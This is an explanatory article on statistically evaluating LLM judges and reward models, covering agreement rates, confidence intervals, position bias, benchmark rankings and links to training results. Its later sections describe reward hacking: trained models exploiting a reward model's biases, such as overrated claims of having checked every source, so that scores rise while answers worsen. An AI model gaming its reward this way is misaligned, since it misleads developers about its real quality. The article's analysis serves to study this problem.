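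When both labels for a pair are defensible, forcing experts to choose one can make the worse judge look better. Suppose that 60 of 100 pairs have one defensible label and 40 have two. Experts choose correctly on all 60, and on the other 40 they happen to choose the shorter answer 70% of the time. Judge A is right on all 60 and picks the longer answer on the other 40. Judge B is right on only 50 of the 60 but picks the shorter answer on the other 40. Judge A agrees with the experts on 72 pairs, and Judge B agrees with them on 78.

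| | Matches the expert's single choice | Gives a defensible label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that picks the longer answer | 60 + 12 = 72% | 100% |
| Judge that picks the shorter answer | 50 + 28 = 78% | 90% |

The second judge has a higher agreement rate even though it makes all the real mistakes, and kappa would rank the two judges the same way. Using the experts' majority vote would make the error worse, because with enough experts the shorter answer would become the label on nearly all of the 40 pairs. The first judge's rate would then fall towards 60%, and the second's would rise towards 90%.

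Builders can avoid this by letting experts mark every label they would accept and counting a verdict as wrong only if it isn't one of them. A tie option helps only partly, because it doesn't separate "equally good" from "it depends on the reader", and people already disagree about when to call a tie. Accepting several labels also makes the test easier, since any verdict counts as right when both labels are acceptable. Builders therefore have to report how many pairs have only one acceptable label, and the judge's accuracy on those pairs alone.

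This approach suits a judge that has to avoid indefensible verdicts. It is less suitable for predicting what a particular group of experts will prefer, because the 70% preference for shorter answers is then real information that a good judge should learn. Stating the intended reader in the instructions would help in both cases and costs much less than collecting more labels.

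## Comparing judge models on the same test set

In published comparisons, one judge often leads another by a point or two. With a few hundred pairs, a lead that small can easily be due to chance, and a different sample of pairs might have reversed it.

### The margin of error of a lead

If a judge agrees with the experts on a share p of n independent pairs, the standard error of its agreement rate is

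√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a judge agrees with experts on 80% of 500 pairs, the standard error of that agreement rate is 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points.

Suppose a second judge scores 77% on the same 500 pairs. Its interval runs from 73.3% to 80.7% and overlaps widely with the first judge's. But comparing the two intervals wastes information, because both judges faced the same pairs, and a hard pair tends to lower both scores. A paired comparison looks only at the pairs where one judge is right and the other is wrong:

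| | Judge B right | Judge B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A right | 355 | 45 | 400 |
| Judge A wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

Judge A's lead is (45 − 30) / 500 = 3 points. If b is the number of pairs that only judge A gets right and c the number that only judge B gets right, the standard error of the lead is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(75 − 225/500) / 500 = 1.7 points

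The 95% interval for the lead is about −0.4 to 6.4 points, a margin of error of 3.4 points. If the judges had been tested on two separate sets of 500 pairs, the margin would have been 5.1 points.

The interval includes zero, so judge B may be just as good, but a true lead of 6 points fits the data as well as no lead does. If the judges were equally good, each of the 75 split pairs would be a coin toss, and McNemar's test shows that a result at least as lopsided as 45 to 30 would come up about 10% of the time. A tester would need about 1,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point lead between judges like these.

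*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, shows how few human labels a paired comparison of judges can need. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. Without seeing either judge's verdicts, one of the researchers labelled those 252 answers and another 252 on which the judges agreed. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%.

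Each of those rates is uncertain by about 2.6 points because the sample of agreements was small. The 1.4-point lead is uncertain by only about 1 point because it depends only on the disagreements, all of which the researcher labelled. The lead shows that DeepSeek was closer to one person's judgement, which may differ from another expert's. The uncertainty calculation assumes that the 3,000 answers are independent, but many of them probably respond to the same questions.

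### Pairs that share a prompt

Test sets often contain several pairs with the same prompt. The right-wrong part of PPE, for example, has five per prompt. A judge that misunderstands the question will probably fail on more than one of them, so five such pairs carry less information than five pairs with different prompts. A common approximation is

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between a judge's results on two pairs with the same prompt. With 500 pairs from 100 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 227, and the margin of error for an 80% agreement rate grows from 3.5 to 5.2 points. For a lead, the relevant correlation is that of the difference between the two judges' results. It may be lower, because a confusing prompt often trips both judges.

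Testers can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap that resamples prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set.
2. Keep all the pairs that belong to each drawn prompt, and calculate judge A's lead on them.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the leads is the confidence interval.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) use this method to compare 17 judges. They keep the two presentations of each pair together, so a pair shown in both orders doesn't count as two.

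Ignoring shared prompts can let a judge's error rate exceed its intended limit. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Ni (2026) examines how much of the grading of AI agents a judge can take over while keeping its error rate below a set limit. Many agents attempt the same tasks, so their results are correlated. A method that assumed independence could approve 98% of the grading for automation, but the actual error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resamples of the tasks.

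With a fixed labeling budget, adding new prompts is usually better than adding more pairs for the old ones. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for benchmark scores. Generating and grading more answers to the same prompts reduces some of the noise, but the noise caused by the choice of prompts shrinks only when the benchmark includes more prompts.

### Picking the best of many judges

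The judge at the top of a table is usually there partly through luck. Suppose ten judges all have a true agreement rate of 80%, and the results of any two differ on 15% of pairs. The highest of the ten scores will average about 82% on a test of 500 pairs and about 84% on a test of 100. On a new set of pairs, the winner's expected score is still 80%.

Comparing every pair of judges makes false positives more likely. Ten judges give 45 comparisons, and if all ten are equally good, an average of about two will still look significant at the usual 5% level. The Holm-Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds. The smallest of the 45 p-values has to be below 0.05 / 45, or about 0.0011, the next below 0.05 / 44, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

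Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, applied this correction after testing nine prompting strategies on five judges. One strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, which was clearly significant after the correction. Another raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, with a p-value of 0.004, which would be significant on its own but was not after the correction.

Soumik's main practical claim is that a cheaper model with the right prompt can beat stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same strategy. This 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that Flash is the better judge, because Flash's result was the highest of 45 combinations and was measured on at most 975 pairs. But Flash was about 15 times cheaper, so roughly equal accuracy would be reason enough to choose it.

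The simplest protection is to choose the judge, its prompt and its other settings on one part of the labelled pairs and report the agreement rate on the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning a judge on data completely separate from the items whose human labels the final analysis will use.

Li and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. In their set-up, JEV's verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold, and GPT-6 Astra decides the other cases. They estimate that, with about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looks best carries a risk of about 45% of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it by the lower end of a confidence interval cuts the risk to about 5%.

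### Too few shared human labels

When several people divide the labelling, any two of them may have labelled very few of the same items. According to SnipVote's summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), validation with a 5% overlap between two people's labels could reach the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time, and could pick the wrong one of ten candidates as the best 65% of the time.

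Picking at random would be wrong 90% of the time, so even sparse labels help. The 65% figure also doesn't measure how much worse the chosen judge is than the best one, and the difference may be small. Error rates this high can occur under ordinary conditions. If one judge is 3 points better than nine equally good rivals, and the results of any two judges again differ on 15% of pairs, the best judge comes first in only about 37% of tests with 100 pairs, compared with about 80% of tests with 500 pairs.

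The recommended overlap is roughly 25% if the judge is not close to the pass mark. Spreading the shared items across the most informative groups of items, rather than choosing them at random, can halve the rate at which good judges fail. For a comparison of two judges, the informative items are those on which they disagree, and the overall agreement rates again need weighting.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises that people label the same randomly chosen items in every condition, with at least 30 labels per condition. That minimum is meant for correcting a judge's scores with a small set of human labels. It is far too low for choosing between good judges, because an agreement rate of 80% on 30 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 points.

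Some fields can't supply many more expert-labelled examples. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, describe an acute shortage of both experts and evaluation data for COBOL and other old programming languages. A tester with too few examples to separate the leading judges may have to treat them as tied and choose between them on price or speed.

### The same conditions for every judge

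Every judge should see each pair in both orders, but the rule for combining the two verdicts can decide which judge wins. In this invented test of 100 pairs, judge C is right more often overall, while judge D rarely changes its verdict:

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 70 | 76 |
| Right in one order only | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong in both orders | 10 | 20 |
| Average over the two orders | 80% | 78% |
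| Correct only if right in both orders | 70% | 76% |
| Changed verdicts left out | 87.5% | 79.2% |

Judge C leads by 2 points, trails by 6 or leads by 8, depending on the scoring rule. The best rule is the one the tester will follow when using the judge. A tester who will show the judge each pair only once, in random order, needs the average. Publishing the first three rows lets readers apply whichever rule suits them.

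Refusals and unreadable verdicts raise the same problem as ties. If a judge refuses 5% of pairs and is right on 90% of the others, its agreement rate is 90% if the refusals are excluded and 85.5% if they count as errors. Li and colleagues count every invalid output as an error and rerun a judge only when a connection fails. This is reasonable for anyone who needs a verdict on every pair.

Giving every LLM judge the same prompt may be unfair, because a prompt can suit one model better than another, as Soumik's results suggest. The alternative is to spend the same effort tuning a prompt for each judge, on separate pairs. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran each LLM judge in two ways, choosing the best of the four answers and rating each answer separately, and reported the better result. This makes a capable judge less likely to score poorly because of an awkward format, but it also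 gives LLM judges two chances at a good score and reward models only one.

Testers also have to decide how much reasoning to allow. Li and colleagues asked all the LLM judges for a verdict and probabilities without a written explanation, and ran most of the reasoning models at low effort. This matches how JEV works and keeps costs down, but some of its competitors might have done better with more reasoning.

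A reward model that outputs only a score can't be tested under quite the same conditions as an LLM judge. The order of the answers doesn't affect its scores, so it loses no points under a rule that penalises verdicts that change with the order. It also almost never produces a tie. However, it usually can't follow a rubric, so the tester can't give it the experts' criteria. Li and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B without the rubric that the LLM judges received, and gave it half a point for an exact tie. Such a comparison shows which works better as supplied, but not which would be better at applying the same instructions.

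### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The tests by Norman, Rivera and Hughes in *Reliability without Validity* show how much a ranking can depend on the test set. They date from March and April 2026. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with each judge's rank in brackets, for eight of the 21 judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
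| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 (15) | 0.65 (7) | 0.87 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.38 (21) | 0.37 (16) | 0.80 (15) |

Across all 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench.

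The MT-Bench ranks deserve little weight. Fifth and seventeenth place differ by only 0.035 in kappa, and each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 if the 2,391 comparisons are treated as independent. The true margin is probably larger because the comparisons all come from the same 80 questions. Llama 3.3 70B's fall on JudgeBench, however, is much too large to be noise. It chose the correct answer in 66% of pairs, compared with 87% for MiniMax M2.7.

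In the full results, MT-Bench ranks the judges differently from JudgeBench and RewardBench. The rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but MT-Bench's correlation with either is only about 0.5. Norman and colleagues give two reasons. The judges' MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences move them many places in the ranking, and MT-Bench measures preference while JudgeBench measures correctness. The researchers recommend testing a judge on at least one preference benchmark and one correctness benchmark.

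The JudgeBench ranking is less fair than it looks for two reasons. First, GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench answers, which may put it at a disadvantage as a judge. It came eighth on MT-Bench and eighteenth on JudgeBench. Second, Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where possible to keep conditions equal. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran without reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was limited to 128 reasoning tokens.

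The list of settings shows no such restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7. Both ranked much higher on JudgeBench (sixth and fifth) than on MT-Bench (twelfth and seventeenth). This may be because only some models could work through the hard problems before answering, or because these two are better at checking solutions than at predicting preferences. Either way, the ranking is a poor guide to how well GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V3.2 would judge with reasoning on.

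### Judges that repeat the same mistake

A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still favor answers because of their position. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items and measured how well the verdicts matched, with 1 meaning perfect repetition. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B (0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988) were the most consistent. They also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.192 and 0.125 respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the weakest, at 0.002.

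The two results are compatible because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time it sees the same pair. Taking a majority vote over five runs removes random variation but not this bias, which can be detected by swapping the order of the answers.

The bias figures are probably about twice as large as they should be under the stated definition, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first position. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the order changed. Each pair with a stable verdict gives one win to each position, so Qwen's first-position share could be at most 9.5 points from 50%. Its reported bias of 0.192, or 19.2 points, makes more sense as the gap between the two positions' shares. Qwen would then have picked one position about 60% of the time, which is still a serious fault, and nearly all its changed verdicts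 would have favoured that position.

Answer order matters more when the judge is unsure. On average, the judges changed 10% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench when the answers were swapped. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 8% to 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, were more stable there than on MT-Bench, changing only about 2% of their verdicts. A judge that rarely changes its verdicts on easy pairs may therefore still change them often on hard ones.

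### How much room the public benchmarks leave

The strongest judges have little room left to improve on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6%, a difference of about three pairs out of 350. Their kappas correspond to agreement on roughly 92% and 94% of all pairs, so the higher percentages probably leave out some verdicts, such as ties. GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the same test. At most 8% of the pairs can still distinguish better judges, and fewer if even a few of the 350 labels are wrong.

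Li and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra tied for the best result on JudgeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on their sample of RewardBench. Across all 4,850 public items, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and cost half as much. But 3,000 of those items test whether an answer matches supplied evidence, so the combined score measures fact-checking more than preferences.

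The combined score also hides where judges differ. JEV was only 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra overall, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. On JudgeBench, however, it was 12 points behind. JEV scored 99.8% on items that all 13 other LLM judges got right, and such items raise every judge's overall score.

RewardBench 2 leaves more room, at least for the models in the table published by Malik and colleagues, which date from 2025 or earlier. The highest average belongs to a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the best score by any model on each subset:

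| Subset | Skywork V2 Llama 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 90.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 88.2 |

Precise instruction following has the most room for improvement, and its labels are unusually trustworthy because a program checks them. But with only 160 prompts, the 66.3% score has a margin of error of about 7 points. The small subsets also make the average less certain. The Skywork model's average has a margin of about 2 points, the same size as its lead over the next model, which scored 82.1.

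Of the two models in the table, the Skywork model scores 18 points higher on Focus and 12 points lower on mathematics, so someone grading mathematics solutions should prefer the other model, despite its lower average. The same Skywork model came last of ten in the ranking by Luo and colleagues.

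## What agreement predicts about rankings and training

An agreement rate measures how often a judge matches human preferences on single pairs of answers, but people mostly use judges to rank models, pick the best of several answers, or train a model. A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank models correctly, and a reward model with a good test score can make a model worse when used to train it.

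### When errors cancel out

Suppose experts prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60 of 100 prompts, and two judges compare the same answers. The first judge makes random mistakes on 30% of pairs, regardless of which model the experts preferred. The second agrees with the experts whenever they preferred B, but it is biased toward B's style and picks B in a quarter of the pairs where they preferred A.

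| | Judge with random errors | Judge that favours B |
|---|---|---|
| A's wins wrongly given to B | 18 | 15 |
| B's wins wrongly given to A | 12 | 0 |
| Agreement with the experts | 70% | 85% |
| A's win rate according to the judge | 54% | 45% |

The judge with the lower agreement rate puts the right model first. If w is A's win rate according to the experts, and a judge is right with probability p on every pair, the judge's win rate for A is

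1/2 + (2p − 1)(w − 1/2)

As long as p is above one half, the measured win rate is on the same side of 50% as w. Random errors shrink A's lead without reversing it, so the tester needs more prompts to detect it. About 100 prompts are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, while a 54% win rate takes about 600. With the second judge, whose errors all favour B, more prompts only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

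High agreement limits how much a judge's errors can distort a ranking. If a judge disagrees with the experts on 15% of the pairs between A and B, its win rate for A can be off by at most 15 points, so A will stay ahead if its true win rate is above 65%. Developers often need to compare models that are closer than this. In practice, many errors cancel out. In the PowerPoint study by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 agreed with people on only 72% of pairs, but its ranking correlated with theirs at 0.96.

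Rankings also depend on which pairs the judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made their errors on different pairs. The rankings got much worse as the errors moved from close pairs to pairs with a wide quality gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two texts differ by 0.2 in strength, the better one should win only 55% of the time, so a wrong verdict is unsurprising and other comparisons easily offset it. With a gap of 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict pulls both texts far from their proper places.

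Brocai and Becker then had six small models rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. On the readability texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in 22% of pairs when the order was reversed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings were about equally close to the teachers' (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of model and text collection, the accuracy of the ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the widest-gap quarter of pairs, but at 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. This supports using wide-gap pairs to check a weak judge that will rank very different texts. They expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and when the systems to be ranked are nearly equal.

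### Judges tested as rankers

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of this kind, compared 48 judges: eight reward models, and ten LLMs that each judged in four ways. Every judge scored the answers of 63 systems (models or configurations of models) to the same 500 prompts. The researchers turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts.

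Kendall's tau measures how closely a judge's ranking of systems matches the human voters' ranking. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.83 when it rated each answer on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", which means that it and the human voters ordered about 8.5% of the pairs of systems differently. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters came second with 0.82. The judging method mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM, and most LLMs ranked systems better when they rated answers one at a time than when they compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model.

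Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues identified two tendencies that an agreement rate does not show. The first is exaggerating differences between systems. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This does not harm a ranking, and judges that did it tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55). The second is bias towards particular systems, which is harmful and correlated with worse rankings (−0.56). Many judges put Athene-70B first, well above its place in the human ranking. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

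Because many judges shared these biases, averaging several judges would not have removed them. However, the humans voted on different prompts and answers from those the judges saw, so some of the apparent bias may come from that difference.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, used a firmer standard: accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the multiple-choice options and had 10 to 27 models answer each benchmark in free text. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its verdicts into a ranking. On four of the benchmarks, this ranking put 6% to 9% of model pairs in a different order than true accuracy did.

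The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, asks obscure factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of them correctly. It still put 80% of model pairs in the right order when it compared answers, but only 62% when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Comparing answers helped three of the four weak judges, but with o3, a strong judge, marking each answer worked about as well or slightly better.

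In about 58% of all comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not determine which was better. A ranking based only on these pairs was still fairly accurate, with a tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. One reason is that weaker models often kept repeating themselves after their final answer, and judges favored answers without the repetition. When the researchers added repetition to one answer in a pair, the rate at which o3 chose that answer fell from 65% to 29%. The effect disappeared when only one of the answers was correct.

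Repetition is therefore a shortcut that happens to coincide with lower accuracy. If a developer fixed a model's repetition without improving its accuracy, the model would still rise in the ranking. Remeli and Hardt did not test models that had been tuned to win comparisons. They also kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, although they report that this had little effect on the result. Their study is good evidence that judges can rank models of quite different ability on questions with a right answer, but much weaker evidence that judges can rank two versions of one model on writing legal memos.

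### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same prompt and a reward model or judge picks the one to use. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of this method. They had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then calculated its score with each of 113 reward models picking the answers. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average results on the seven tests. The factuality subset was the best predictor, and the mathematics subset predicted mathematics and coding results especially well.

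This correlation covers reward models that ranged from poor to excellent. It helps a developer choose between them, but it does not show how much a particular one will gain. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gain directly with

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks)

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time.

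Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got bad ones, and GPT-5's scores reflected this difference. That doesn't help in choosing between four answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The answers were also close in quality, since three of the four came from the same 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in two-thirds of cases.

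Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. But where GPT-5's scores had tied and the reference scores had not, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so it could clearly detect differences that its scores did not record.

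### Nine reward models put to use

Training is a harder test, and an expensive one, because each reward model requires a separate training run and fresh human ratings. Frick and colleagues did this for PPE in 2024:

1. They chose nine popular general-purpose reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench.
2. They collected 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each.
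3. Each reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring one became the chosen answer, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected answer. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.
4. They trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine sets of pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from a fixed set of pairs.
5. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days, together with three untrained models. Users cast 12,190 votes.

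The table compares the resulting ratings with each reward model's accuracy on PPE's right-wrong pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on right-wrong pairs | Rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (Llama before training) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
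| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. The top model leads the untrained Llama by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron, by far the largest, produced no improvement.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models in PPE barely predicted the ratings. This makes sense because the training compared answers from a single model, so recognising a stronger model's answers didn't help. They also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average performance did. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where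 the reward model is weak.

Scores on the first RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings, probably in large part because of the choice of reward models. All nine had high scores, and among such models a slightly higher score may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than ability. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which is a sign of such tuning. Gera and colleagues also suspect that some newer reward models are overfitted to RewardBench. A sample that included poor reward models might well have shown a positive correlation, so the negative one is no reason to prefer a reward model with a low RewardBench score.

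The sample is also small. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. For the right-wrong pairs, the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.60, which falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. The best predictor had an advantage because Chatbot Arena users supplied both the test labels and the final ratings. A reward model that matches their votes may be less useful for training a model that has to satisfy experts such as pharmacists.

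### Reinforcement learning with RewardBench 2

DPO uses a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones, which can be unlike any in the test set. Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 17 reward models. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on their reward models' preference data averaged 60.3.

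Training with the reward models that scored worst on RewardBench 2 gave poor results. But above a fairly low score, a higher score did not predict better results. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the model to about the level of the DPO version.

Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They had been built on a different base model from the one being trained (Llama Instruct instead of Tulu), or trained on prompts from a different source. The mismatch in base models did the most harm, and the harm persisted when the researchers changed a key training setting. They recommend using a top reward model's data and method to train a reward model from one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished one.

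The researchers reported the best checkpoint (saved version) from each set of runs, so if a model improved at first and then got worse, the published results would show only the improvement. A developer who also picks the best checkpoint needs a reliable way to identify it, and the reward model's own score can't provide one.

### Why training finds a reward model's mistakes

Wang and colleagues, who trained a model with a bonus for self-praise, write a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

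score = true quality + bias + noise

Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by exploiting the scorer's bias. At first it often does both. Past some point, the model may gain more from the bias, so that its score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites the standard demonstration by Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a second, "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. Optimising against the first reward model beyond a certain point lowered the gold score.

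A fixed test set reveals little about how a reward model will fail in training, because it contains few of the answers that training will produce. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model badly overrates, such as a confident claim to have checked every source. A test set of 500 pairs has 1,000 answers, so about one of them contains the trick, and getting that pair wrong lowers the reward model's accuracy by only 0.2 points. In best-of-16 selection, the trick will appear among the 16 answers for about 1.6% of prompts.

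Reinforcement learning has a much larger effect. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. With this penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score / β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the trick adds 1 point to an answer's score and β is 0.1, the answer's probability is multiplied by an extra factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If all other answers score the same, the trick goes from appearing in 1 in 1,000 answers to appearing in about 96% of them. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

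Best-of-N selection can also give worse results if N is large enough. When Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 programs written for the same coding task, many of the models started to pick worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

### Newer measurements

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a reward model's accuracy is only weakly linked to training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement on that measure stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, so a mismatch between test and training prompts can't explain the weak correlation.

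Their explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings affect training more than others. Suppose a model's answers currently average 5 points, and the reward model wrongly scores one answer 3 and a slightly better one 2. Both scores are below average, so training makes both answers rarer and the mistake has little effect. If a bad answer scores 7, training makes it more common, which is a real problem, especially if the model already writes it often.

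Some reward model errors help training. If the model being trained often writes mediocre answers and rarely excellent ones, rewarding the mediocre ones can make them so common that the excellent ones almost disappear. A reward model that underrates the mediocre answers avoids this. Shang and colleagues therefore propose an accuracy measure that ignores wrong rankings in which all the rejected answers score below the trained model's current average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

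*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was within 1 point of each other on each of three test sets, including RewardBench 2 and PPE's user votes. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

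The difference seems to lie in the reasons for the verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The better reply is sympathetic and also happens to use bullet points. A reward model that prefers it for the bullet points is marked correct on the test, but using that reward model in training teaches the trained model to write bullet points. On one test set, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

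Across the seven reward models tested, accuracy correlated with the final results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But the low figures for accuracy seem to depend heavily on RRM-32B, which failed badly in a way its accuracy did not predict. For the other six models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81, so accuracy ranked those models reasonably well. Checking the reasons also has a weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them.

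Test sets predict training results somewhat better when they more closely match how the reward model will be used. Reward model rankings from *Personalized RewardBench* matched the models' PPO training results more closely than rankings from two older personalised test sets did, but the rank correlation was still just 0.37. The published values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, so the improvement could be due to chance.

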